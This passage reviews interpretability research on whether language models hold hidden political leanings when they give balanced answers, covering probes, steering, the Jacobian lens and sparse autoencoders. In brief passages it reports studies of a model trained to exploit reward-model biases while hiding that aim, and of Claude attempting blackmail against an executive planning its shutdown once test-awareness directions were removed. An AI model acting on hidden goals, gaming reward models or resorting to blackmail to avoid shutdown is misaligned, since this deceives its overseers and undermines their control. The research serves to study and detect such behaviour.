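Kim and colleagues also ran the probes over essays written without an assigned politician or outlet. In a Mistral essay that set out both sides of immigration, the score moved left where supporters described its benefits and right where opponents described its problems. They present this as a way to monitor the perspective a model adopts. Under hypothesis (c), though, a non-answer would produce the same pattern, because the probe would follow the slant of each passage even if the model favoured neither side.

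Steering gives stronger evidence that the direction does some work in the model. Kim and colleagues replaced the output h of each selected head with

h + ασw

where σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations and α runs from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). They generated 1,134 short statements on nine issues, and GPT-4o rated their politics on a seven-point scale. Its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters on a sample of 21. The correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna.

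Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and less well on free speech and trust in science. In Llama 2, steering layers 1 to 21 changed the politics of the text, but steering later layers had almost no effect. At steering strengths beyond ±30, fewer than 40% of the outputs were coherent. Even within that range, the text could be inconsistent. One statement steered to be conservative supported letting everyone marry a person of their choice, then said that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

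The prompts for this experiment began the reply with "I believe that", so the model had already started to give an opinion. The results show that the direction can change which opinion follows, but not that the direction affects replies in which the model gives no opinion.

### Why one axis mixes several disagreements

American lawmakers who favour low taxes usually also favour restrictions on abortion. Training a probe on them doesn't determine which of the two positions it detects, because either one predicts the label. This makes the probe unreliable for a person, party or reply that combines positions differently. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of France's National Front, which people usually call far right although it supports some left-leaning economic policies.

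A single political score near zero could describe very different texts. If economics is scored from −1 (equality) to 1 (markets), civil questions are scored from −1 (liberty) to 1 (authority), and the two scores are added, a libertarian text scores 1 − 1 = 0. A text advocating both redistribution and strict authority also scores 0, as does a text with no political content.

Hu and colleagues therefore learnt separate vectors for four dimensions:

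| Dimension | Left-leaning concept | Right-leaning concept |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

They had GPT-4o write one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement about each of 970 news headlines on 17 topics. They then recorded last-token activations in eight open models and fitted directions in three ways: the difference of means, logistic regression, and the main direction of variation among the differences between paired statements.

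Logistic regression best predicted the political side of unseen statements, with average accuracies from 92% to 96% depending on the model. The difference-of-means method ranged from 64% to 92%. These figures somewhat overstate accuracy because they come from whichever layer did best.

The vectors for different political dimensions can also overlap. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing concept, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. The early overlap may partly reflect the method or the wording. These correlations come from the variation-based method, which was the weakest of the three at classifying statements, and layer 8 is early enough for shared vocabulary to matter.

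The comparison with an ordinary left–right probe is more persuasive. The single-axis probe did about as well as the separate probes on statements like those in the training set. On material from a political quiz and a media-bias test, its accuracy fell while the separate probes stayed accurate. Issues within one dimension may need separating too. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* reports removing an LGBTQ component from a shared "social values" representation, which left a signal specific to abortion.

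This is a reason to report several scores for non-answers. A model that is economically left-wing and socially traditional would look neutral on a single axis, and its hedges would seem to show no political leaning even though they did.

### Forecasting what people prefer

Ball and colleagues used the party as the label, and their controls are a good model for other studies. Their probes distinguished the parties' statements with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) above 96% on held-out material. The average F1 fell to about 33% when they shuffled the party labels and to 24% with random weights. The probes were therefore detecting information tied to the labels, although the held-out statements came from the same kind of voting-advice material as the training set.

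A probe only gives a direction, so Ball and colleagues looked for parts of the network whose output lies along it. Each feed-forward step outputs a sum of many fixed vectors, weighted according to the input. They selected the vectors that pointed most strongly along or against a party's probe direction, then reversed each one's contribution and kept only the vectors whose reversal made the party's name less likely as the next word.

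Election forecasts made from the activations of these vectors improved most on those made from the model's output when the voter description included age, education or employment, particularly for the United States and the United Kingdom. The gains were also clearest when the output probabilities were spread over many options.

One of their checks used 1,280 non-political questions, such as which ice cream flavour a described person would order. Scaling up the party vectors still made the party's name more likely, while random vectors of the same size had no significant effect. This confirms that the vectors promote party words and shows that they can do so even when the question isn't political.

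Ball and colleagues state that their findings do not imply that language models hold political beliefs or preferences. They regard the activations as statistical associations that the model learnt in training between kinds of people and political outcomes. For example, a model can link retired homeowners with a conservative party just as it links them with gardening.

### What each kind of label rewards

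| Labels | Material | What lowers the probe's error |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers' voting scores (Kim and colleagues) | Prompts naming a politician | Recognising the name and knowing the person's party and record |
| Authors' party (Tam) | Tweets | Any mark of the party, including slogans, tone and current targets of criticism |
| Party positions (Ball and colleagues) | Answers from voting-advice tools | Knowing which party takes a position, or recognising how it explains itself |
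| Contrasting statements (Hu and colleagues) | Text written by GPT-4o | Telling GPT-4o's version of a left-wing statement from its version of a right-wing one |

None of these labels records what the model being tested would choose. The model's own leaning could still lie along the direction the probe learns, but the training doesn't select for it. To train a probe for that leaning, a researcher would have to label questions by the side the model takes when it answers, then test the probe on questions where it hedges or refuses.

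### Why zero is not neutral

Training a probe does not guarantee that a score of zero means political neutrality. So if a probe gives a balanced reply about abortion a score of 0.3, where positive means right-wing, that score alone does not show that the reply, or the model, leans right.

One reason is that zero depends on how the researcher sets up the probe. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses a common version of the difference-of-means probe that places the boundary at h · w = 0. If every activation in the two-dimensional example had 10 added to its first entry, that rule would class all four texts as right-wing, although the distances between them would not change. Logistic regression fits a constant to correct for this, but that constant depends on the mix of training texts. With three times as many Republican as Democratic texts, the constant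 is higher by log 3, or about 1.1, than with equal numbers, and the probe gives a text that fits both parties equally well a 75% chance of being Republican.

The labels are DW-NOMINATE scores, which place members of Congress relative to one another, so there is no particular reason to treat a score of zero as fair or moderate. Pew Research Center put the average House Democrat at about −0.38 and the average House Republican at about 0.51 in the 2021–2022 Congress, and the midpoint between those averages is 0.065.

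This affects how to read Kim and colleagues' own results. They had each model write 90 essays without assigning a perspective, and the average token scored 0.054 for Llama 2, 0.048 for Vicuna and 0.143 for Mistral. All three scores are to the right of zero, but those for Llama 2 and Vicuna are slightly to the left of that party midpoint. GPT-4o placed the same models' unsteered "I believe" statements on the liberal side. The essays and statements were different texts, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but anyone who took the sign of the probe score as the model's politics would have reached the opposite conclusion from GPT-4o's ratings.

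The larger difficulty is that a neutral reply is unlike anything in the training set. The probe learnt to separate two kinds of partisan text, and an assistant's reply differs from both in length, formality, and its use of headings and lists. Any of these differences can change the score, because training never required their effect to be zero. In one of Tam's cases, a model's activations on a set of prompts averaged 0.169, compared with 0.080 for Republican tweets, even though the model's replies were balanced.

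Probes for other concepts also have this problem. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a threshold so that 10% of positions in a general text collection would exceed it. In answers full of numbers, 3.8% of positions exceeded it, and in chat instructions, 12.7% did.

In the two-dimensional example, a balanced abortion reply with activation (1.5, 1) gets a ridge score of 0.38, well to the right of zero. But a steak recipe in the same list format would score 0.36 if its activation were (1, 0.5). In that case, nearly all of the abortion reply's apparent leaning would come from something it shares with the recipe.

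### Controls that supply a reference point

Running the probe on non-political replies shows how much the format alone changes its score. These replies should come from the same model, match the political replies in length and layout, and include refusals and hedges as well as lists. For example, a refusal to discuss abortion is better compared with a refusal to recommend a medicine than with a recipe.

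Running the probe on political text that involves no dispute tests how much the subject alone affects the score. An explanation of how a bill becomes law shares many words with a reply about a contested bill, but it gives the model no side to take. If both score 0.3, the score probably comes from political vocabulary.

Balanced replies written by people are another possible reference, if readers from both sides judge them fair. Half should put the left-wing case first and half the right-wing case, since the last paragraph may dominate the final activation. Balanced replies from the model under test aren't enough on their own, because they may contain any political tilt the model has, and subtracting their average would then remove the tilt the researcher is trying to measure.

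Lists of both sides' arguments are more suitable than centrist articles, because a centrist article argues for a moderate policy. Centrist articles can still show whether the probe orders positions sensibly. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) found that in two models, left, centre and right texts lie roughly in order along one direction, with the centre texts forming a denser band of their own.

The most useful control may be a mirrored pair: two replies in the assistant's usual style, one arguing for the left-wing position and one for the right-wing position, at equal length and strength. If their scores are s_L and s_R, the researcher can rescale the score of a neutral reply as

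s′ = (s − m) / g

where m = (s_L + s_R)/2 is the midpoint and g = (s_R − s_L)/2 is half the gap. A rescaled score of −1 then matches left-wing advocacy and 1 matches right-wing advocacy. Suppose the left-wing reply scores −0.1 and the right-wing one 0.5. The midpoint is 0.2 and half the gap is 0.3, so a neutral reply that scores 0.23 has a rescaled score of 0.1. If g is close to zero, the probe can't distinguish the two sides in the assistant's style at all, and its score for a neutral reply has no political meaning.

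Two replies can differ by accident, so the researcher needs pairs on many issues and should report how much their midpoints vary. If the midpoints range from 0.1 to 0.3, a neutral reply at 0.23 is not evidence of a tilt.

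## Reading a withheld answer through the words a model is ready to say

A political probe's findings depend on its labels. Other readouts need no political labels because they translate an activation into words. The simplest, the *logit lens*, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into word probabilities. It works fairly well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, which store information in a different form.

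*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens* to correct for that difference.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose we add a small vector δ to an activation h at one layer and token position t. The later layers pass the change on, and the last layer's vector at position t′ (the same position or a later one) changes by approximately

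(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t) δ

The term in brackets is a *Jacobian*, a table showing how much each number in the final vector changes per unit change in each number of h. In Llama 3.1 8B it would have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

Gurnee and colleagues computed these tables for 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text. They averaged them over the prompts and over all the pairs of positions t and t′, which gave one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last step:

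lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The norm function rescales the vector, W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Replacing J with the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, gives the logit lens.

The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later in the text. Each row of W_U J is a direction for one token, which researchers can use to steer the model or to probe for that token without collecting labelled texts.

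The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes an activation's general effect on what the model says with its effect in that particular prompt. Suppose a direction encodes support for legal abortion. It might raise the score of "yes" by 2 when the user asks whether abortion should be legal, and lower it by 2 when the user asks whether abortion should be banned. Averaged over equal numbers of both questions, its effect on "yes" is zero. If the same direction raises "rights" in both cases, that effect remains in the average. So the lens could miss a verdict expressed as "yes" or "no" but still show one side's vocabulary, which on its own may reflect only the slant of the text.

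Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a listed word as being on the model's mind. The formula supports a narrower claim, that the activation would make the word more likely in an average context.

### Words that never reach the output

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The word lists were mostly noise in roughly the first third of its layers and showed the next word of the output in the last few. In the layers between, they often contained words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. For example, when the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", the list included "spider". When the researchers swapped the activation's "spider" component for an "ant" component, the model wrote "6". Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, these swaps produced the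 matching new answer 70% of the time.

A word can also appear in the list without affecting what the model writes. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared whether the model had to name the language or just continue the passage. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. Finding "conservative" in a readout would therefore not show that a conservative leaning affects the reply.

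One experiment tested the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in *reward models*, the programs that score replies during training, and to hide this aim from users. At the start of the model's replies, the lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias", even when the user had only asked for 17 times 23. The lens found neither word in a comparison model without the hidden aim. When applied to the model with the hidden aim, the logit lens did not find either word.

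In the experiment closest to a contested political question, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the opening of Claude's reply, committing it to the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" became prominent in the readout, much more so than when they committed Claude to its preferred option or to a factual error. Claude's text showed no such objection. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and in nearly all the others it simply ended its reply.

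This is some evidence that a model can have a disposition that its text doesn't show, as hypothesis (a) requires. But the researchers knew Claude's preferences only because it had already stated them in a forced choice, and "BUT" doesn't indicate which side the model prefers. We still don't know whether a model that hedges about animal welfare has a preference before anyone makes it choose.

### The assistant's point of view

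Gurnee and colleagues also compared Claude with its base model. In one test, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain has gone. While the post-trained model was still processing the message, its top words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model's top words at the same point included "pain", "now" and "feels", although it later wrote a similar reply. In nine messages that mentioned a bereavement in passing, words of sympathy also tended to appear earlier in the post-trained model. The researchers conclude that post-training gives these representations the assistant's point of view.

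This suggests reading a model's activations while it processes a political question, before it writes any arguments that could affect the result. But for a question about abortion, a post-trained model's activations might correspond to words like "controversial" or "careful", which would show that the model had identified the topic as contested, but not that it favoured a side.

The lens also picks up role-play. When Claude was playing a character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the start of its turn. They did not when it was answering as itself, and they never did in the base model. This could help with the problem Khetan and Khetan had in separating a model's politics from those of the character it is playing. A reader could tell from the two words that the model was playing a part, but not what it would otherwise have said.

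### An outside review and a partial replication

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* is an outside researcher's assessment of the work, written at Anthropic's request. The reviewer was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives a useful but imperfect view of it. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, partly because people will misinterpret the word lists. The lens is therefore better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

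The reviewer and two collaborators built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts. They reproduced several findings, but some effects were weak. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with an unspoken middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so the test did not show that Qwen relied on the middle step.

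The reviewer also questioned some of the steering results. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Claude read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario". They inferred that recognising the test had helped to keep the model from attempting blackmail. The reviewer pointed out that the intervention may simply have stopped the model from writing those words in its reasoning, which would change everything it wrote next. A political experiment would face the same objection. Pushing a model towards "oppose" could make it write the word and then argue consistently with it, even if it had no leaning beforehand.

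### Comparing two sets of words

A long list of words can be interpreted in many ways, so some researchers choose two opposing sets of words in advance and compare their scores. Davide and Collovà (2026) did this in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* with Minerva-7B-Instruct, whose base model was trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They tested professional risks and factual falsehoods, not politics.

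The researchers wrote 124 pairs of prompts in twelve categories of risk, each with a risky prompt and a control that differed in a few words. In one pair, the user asks for a slide of unpublished revenue figures, for outside investors in the risky prompt and for the board that approved the figures in the control. The model complied with both prompts in 59 pairs and refused both out of caution in another 20. So in 79 of the 124 pairs, its behaviour gave no sign that it distinguished the risky prompt from the control.

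For each category, Davide and Collovà chose a set A of words that signal compliance and a set B that signal refusal or caution. They took the Jacobian lens scores before softmax and computed

m = (highest score in A) − (highest score in B)

They averaged m over a band of later layers to get M, then subtracted the control's value:

s = M(risky prompt) − M(control)

A negative s means that the risky prompt shifted the model towards the cautious words, but compliance can still lead. If M is 0.4 for the risky prompt and 1.5 for the control, s is −1.1 even though compliance leads for both prompts.

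Only two of the twelve categories showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. They were sycophancy, where the user asks the model to confirm something false (average s = −1.10), and disclosure of confidential information (−1.04). Administrative impartiality, the category that sounds closest to politics, showed no significant difference, but most categories had only ten pairs, so a real effect could easily have been missed. Davide and Collovà did not test whether the margin affects the model's behaviour.

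The choice of words can also create a difference between prompts. A typical sycophancy pair asks the model to confirm that 1 + 3 makes five in one prompt and four in the control, and the two word sets include the Italian for "correct" and "wrong". The margin could differ between these prompts because the model can add, whether or not it was inclined to contradict the user. In a political version, "support" and "oppose" could similarly reflect which side the question describes.

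Davide and Collovà tested for causation in a second experiment, on 25 facts. The model often answered as if a false premise in the question were true, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" In 25 wrong replies, the correct word was among the lens's top ten. Removing the direction for the false word during generation corrected 11 of these replies, while removing a random direction corrected none.

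The researchers also trained a linear probe on 640 prompts to detect false premises. It was 77% accurate at its best layer, but removing its direction restored no correct answers and changed only three replies. A direction that predicts a label well may therefore have little effect on the output. The comparison somewhat favours the lens, because each lens direction corresponded to the specific wrong word, while the probe detected falsehood in general. The researchers also removed the probe's direction only in later layers, where probes were about 61% accurate.

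Lens directions may work mainly by blocking words. When Davide and Collovà removed the direction for the correct word from prompts that the model had answered correctly, the word disappeared from 99 of 116 replies. In one reply, the model kept the sentence but lost the artist's name, attributing the *Mona Lisa* to "an Italian artist named Italian painter".

### Choosing a side and disclosing the disagreement

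When a model hedges, it may have chosen no side or chosen one without stating it. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, studied a related case using probes with non-political labels. They gave Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, a question and two documents with incompatible answers, such as one that dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and another that dated it to 1989. The model often gave one date and did not mention the conflict, even when the prompt asked it to.

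Assefa and Cho fitted one direction for which document the model followed and another for whether it disclosed the disagreement. The direction for the chosen document worked best at layer 13, averaged over the tokens around the answer. It ranked a random answer from the second document above a random answer from the first about 99% of the time. Steering along it raised the share of answers taken from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and steering the other way lowered the share to 32.2%.

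Disclosure was easiest to predict at layer 17, just before the reply began, but the signal was weaker. Assefa and Cho tried steering the model on 109 prompts where it had ignored the request to describe the conflict. Pushing towards disclosure made it acknowledge the conflict in up to 29 of them. Adding a second direction, which discouraged the model from settling on one answer, raised this to 46. In Gemma 3 1B, the two signals also peaked at different layers, but steering the choice of document had only a small effect, and Assefa and Cho did not steer disclosure.

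A probe that separates hedged from direct political replies might therefore detect only whether the model will present a disagreement, not which side it favours. The experiment also differs from a political non-answer, because Qwen stated its choice and left out the conflict, whereas a hedging assistant describes the conflict without stating a choice. Qwen's choice was much harder to read before it began answering than while it was answering. If the same is true of political verdicts, a probe may find little in a reply that never reaches one.

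### A worked illustration with a hedged policy question

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used the logit lens or the Jacobian lens on political or moral non-answers. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), the nearest work on moral questions, used the Jacobian lens on eight small models. The lens could distinguish moral matters from other kinds of judgement, such as etiquette, even when the prompt was only about whether something was good or bad. But the models were completing short phrases, and detecting that a question is moral doesn't show whether a model has an answer to it.

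The following figures are therefore invented to show how a margin could work. Suppose we ask an assistant whether it agrees or disagrees that the minimum wage should rise, and it replies that economists differ. We read the lens at the last token before the reply, in middle layers chosen in advance. As researchers did for "yes" and "no" in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), we add up the probabilities of variants with different capitals and spacing. The margin is

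m = log(P(agree) / P(disagree))

| Statement | P(agree) | P(disagree) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum wage should rise | 0.60% | 0.20% | 1.10 |
| The minimum wage should not rise | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.69 |
| Paris is in France | 2.40% | 0.10% | 3.18 |
| Paris is in Spain | 0.10% | 1.20% | −2.48 |

Most of the apparent support for a rise is acquiescence. In the first row, "agree" is three times as probable as "disagree", but it is also ahead for the opposite statement, and half the difference between the two margins is only 0.2. The same calculation gives 2.8 for the two statements about Paris, so the readout can detect a clear verdict, but it shows at most a slight one about wages.

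A real test would need further controls:

- **The options' order.** Gurnee and colleagues found that merely mentioning a concept can bring it into the readout almost as strongly as an instruction to think about it. The researcher should therefore list "agree" first in half the prompts, and also read an open version of the question that contains neither word.
- **Other answer words.** "Support" and "oppose" should give the same result as "agree" and "disagree". Some models split "disagree" into two tokens, and the standard lens has no single direction for a word like that.
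- **A baseline without the claim.** In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers counted words related to falsity in the lens readout and compared the count with a baseline that contained no such fact. The political equivalent is a neutral passage about how governments set the minimum wage.
- **The order of the arguments.** Because the lens includes words the model may say later, a positive margin could mean only that the coming reply will present the supporters first. The researcher can instruct the model to begin with one side or the other and check whether the margin follows.

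As with output probabilities, the two words' combined share of the readout also matters. In the first row it is only 0.8%, so nearly all of the readout is on other words.

### Descriptions in full sentences

A list of single words can contain "wage", "workers" and "harm" without showing whether the harm comes from raising the wage or from leaving it alone. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into learned features, which aren't limited to single words, but someone has to work out what each feature means. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe activations in ordinary prose instead.

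Their method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a written description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average of

‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

so the verbalizer earns a better score when its text contains what the reconstructor needs. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

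A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that every sentence in the explanation is true. The researchers found that the explanations included invented details, which usually fitted the general theme. If a text mentioned a historical dynasty, for example, the explanation might name a king who wasn't in the text. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be correct.

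This is a serious problem for political non-answers. When an assistant hedges about abortion, abortion is the theme and the side it favours is a detail. If an explanation says the model "privately supports abortion rights", the subject could therefore be right and the support made up. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model, so it may supply whatever opinion its training text associates with AI assistants.

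Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some explanations by editing them. In one case, an explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit references to mouse references, passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the resulting activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. A researcher could similarly change "supports" to "opposes" in an explanation of a hedged reply and see whether the model's later forced choice changes. A successful edit would show only that the new activation can produce that choice, so the researcher would also need to check that the original explanation predicted the model's choice without steering.

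## A worked case: the neutral answers of Llama 3.1 8B

In two papers from June 2026, Wendy Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, carries out most of the steps described so far on one small model. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam trains a partisan probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and uses it to steer the model. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam applies the probe to the same model's balanced answers and to its base model, and concludes that post-training "severs" the path from the model's partisan structure to its text. The numbers Tam reports don't support a conclusion that strong.

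### A probe trained on congressional tweets

Tam took 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labelled with its author's party. For every layer of the Instruct model, Tam saved the activation at each tweet's last token and fitted a logistic regression to predict the party. Tam scored each regression by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and then rose slowly to 0.945 at the deepest layer.

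Tam chose layer 18 because a change made at the last layer would have no later layers to act through, and at layer 14 the representation had only begun to stabilise. At layer 18 the AUC was 0.945 over the whole collection and 0.935 in cross-validation, where each tweet's score comes from a probe fitted without that tweet. Even 0.935 may be too high, because the probe may have succeeded partly by identifying authors. Tam doesn't report keeping each member's tweets together when splitting the data.

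### Asking the model directly

When Tam showed the Instruct model one tweet at a time and asked for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. This accuracy isn't directly comparable to the AUC of 93.5%, which is the share of pairs of tweets, one from each party, that are ranked correctly. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how often the model represents the party internally but fails to state it.

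Tam points out that many tweets carry no partisan signal, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus", and that these hurt accuracy more than AUC. We can estimate how much more. Suppose a share q of each party's tweets gives no clue, the probe scores those in the middle, and it separates all the others perfectly. Only a pair of two uninformative tweets is then a coin toss, so

AUC = 1 − q²/2

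accuracy = 1 − q/2

An AUC of 0.935 implies that q is 0.36, which gives an accuracy of 82%. Tam also reports that the two parties' average scores are 1.94 standard deviations apart, which implies an accuracy of about 83% if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. So a fairer comparison is roughly 83% against 64%.

The probe also had the advantage of training on a huge set of labelled tweets, while the model answered without seeing any examples. The model may also answer with one party's name too often, which would lower its accuracy even if its probabilities ranked the tweets well. A researcher could check this by computing an AUC from the model's log-odds of "Republican" over "Democrat". Tam is probably right that the activations hold more party information than the model's answers express, but the two published figures don't measure how much more. This information is about who wrote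 a tweet, and the model has no evident reason to withhold it.

### A balanced model to the right of the Republicans

For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave the base and Instruct models 84 prompts, on topics ranging from politics to the best way to cook a steak. Tam then projected each model's layer-18 activation onto the probe's direction, ω̂. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253. The Instruct model's ranged from −0.011 to 0.388 and averaged 0.169, while Republican tweets average 0.080. Taken at face value, these scores place the Instruct model, which writes balanced lists, about twice as far to the right as the average Republican tweet, with almost no scores on the Democratic side. A researcher who looked only at these scores could have concluded that Llama was hiding conservative views.

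Tam instead treats the narrower spread of the Instruct model's scores as the real effect of post-training. On this account, the partisan signal varied widely before post-training and much less after it. The Instruct model's range is less than a quarter as wide as the base model's, but a range depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 84 prompts, so one odd completion could account for much of the difference.

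The probe may also have widened the base model's range of scores, because Tam fitted it only on the Instruct model. In the base model, the same direction could reflect differences unrelated to party. Fitting a second probe on the base model and scoring both models with both probes would show whether the Instruct model's range is actually narrower.

### Splitting the score with a sparse autoencoder

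To find out where the 0.169 comes from, Tam split the activations into learned features with a *sparse autoencoder*. Each feature j has a fixed direction d_j, and together the features form the network's dictionary. One half of the network, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation x, giving a number f_j. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + Σ f_j d_j

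The vector b is the *decoder bias*, which the network learns in training and adds to every reconstruction. The network is trained to minimize the error, e = x − x̂.

Researchers also have to force the network to use few features, or the list of active features is too long to interpret. Tam first penalized the size of the f values, but more than 27,000 of the 32,768 features were still active for an average activation. The final version uses a stricter rule called TopK, which keeps the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero. This loses some information. At layer 18, a probe given only the 64-feature code had an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the full activation.

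Because the partisan score is a projection, it splits into the same parts as the activation:

x · ω̂ = b · ω̂ + Σ f_j (d_j · ω̂) + e · ω̂

These are the averages over the 84 prompts:

| Part of the score | Average |
|---|---|
| Decoder bias | 0.114 |
| Features pushing right (about 34 per prompt) | 0.232 |
| Features pushing left (about 30 per prompt) | −0.191 |
| Error | 0.013 |
| Total (after rounding) | 0.169 |

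The features' contributions almost cancel out, for a net of 0.041. The feature counts add up to 64, the limit for one token position, so each score apparently describes a single position rather than a whole reply. If that position is the end of the prompt, to match the last token of each tweet, the score describes the model before it starts writing its balanced answer.

### What the constant can and can't explain

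The decoder bias, which is the same for every prompt, makes up 68% of the average score. Tam takes this as good evidence that the score isn't political. According to *The Neutral Mask*, the figure of 0.114 is where congressional tweets fall on the partisan axis, and the dictionary absorbed that position because Tam trained it on those tweets.

That explanation doesn't fit the other numbers. The average of all the tweets must lie between the Democratic and Republican averages. The higher of these is the Republican average, 0.080, so the average tweet cannot score 0.114. The bias need not equal the average activation, which also includes whatever the features typically add.

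The constant also can't explain why the Instruct model outscores Republican tweets, since the same constant is part of the tweets' scores. If both averages are on the same scale, we can subtract it from each:

| | Total | Decoder bias | Features and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Republican tweet | 0.080 | 0.114 | −0.034 |
| Instruct model, average prompt | 0.169 | 0.114 | 0.055 |

The whole gap of 0.089 is in the last column. The Instruct model's score is far from zero because of the bias, but zero is not a meaningful neutral point for this probe. We have to look at the features to explain the surprising comparison with Republicans.

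### Writing style mistaken for leaning

Feature 32143 in the dictionary made the largest contribution on every prompt except the steak prompt, or 83 of the 84. Tam read the 20 tweets that activate it most strongly. Their subjects included the withdrawal from Afghanistan, civil rights and fentanyl, but they shared a format, with numbered items, lettered sub-points, cited statistics and the tone of an official inquiry. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20.

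The Instruct model writes similarly when it sets out both sides. Tam concludes that the feature tracks a formal, structured style that the model learned in post-training, and that this style counts as Republican only because Republicans used it more in this collection of tweets. If Democrats had posted most of the numbered lists, the same balanced answers would have scored further left.

The effect is smaller than Tam's main figure suggests, though. The feature's average strength is 1.2 and its alignment with the probe is 0.027, so it adds about 0.03 to the score. Tam describes this as 79.4% of the feature contribution, but that is a percentage of the 0.041 left after much larger leftward and rightward contributions cancel. The feature supplies only about 14% of the total rightward contribution. If a feature that lowers the score by 0.03 had been inactive, the net contribution would have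 risen to 0.071, and the style feature's share would have dropped below half without any change in style.

Without the feature, the Instruct model would still average about 0.137, well above the Republican tweets. The feature can account for at most 36% of the 0.089 gap, and for less if Republican tweets also activate it. The rest may also be style, spread over dozens of other features, but the decomposition doesn't show that.

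A more direct test would change only the format. If style is responsible, the political answers should move left when the model writes them as plain paragraphs, and answers about steak should move right when it writes them as formal numbered lists.

Research on other subjects has run into the same confusion. *Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs* compared models aligned on data from American and British groups. A difference-of-means direction at layer 18 correlated strongly with punctuation and text structure, so someone could easily have mistaken it for a difference in national preferences. *Assert, don't describe* studied how training text about animal welfare affects small models and found that an apparent effect on stance was an effect on vocabulary. It disappeared when the model was offered an alternative text with matching vocabulary.

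The prompt's wording can also skew the answer, as Chalkidis found with templated prompts. Tam's prompts include "Packing the Supreme Court would be...", and "packing" is a term favoured by critics of enlarging the Court, so a hostile completion may reflect the wording more than the model's leanings.

### What it means for a policy feature to be silent

The other main finding in *The Neutral Mask* is that five features, which Tam labels policy features, fired occasionally in the base model but did not fire on any of the 84 prompts in the Instruct model. One of them fires on attacks on the Biden administration over matters such as tax enforcement, immigration and censorship, and the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly were all Republican. Another fires on tweets about voting rights and democracy, and its top 30 were all Democratic.

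Recognisable Republican talking points contributed nothing to the 0.169, which is better evidence than the decoder bias that it isn't a concealed conservative message. It is weaker evidence that the model has no political preference, because the features respond to the slogans of members of Congress. A model could consistently favour abortion rights without any internal activity resembling an attack on the tax authorities.

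Under the TopK rule, "silent" also means only that a feature was not among the 64 strongest. If a policy feature has a strength of 0.5 before the rule applies and 64 other features are stronger, the rule sets it to zero, and it looks the same as a feature that was never there. After post-training, features for layout and tone may take up more of the 64 places. Tam could check this by looking at the strengths before the cut-off.

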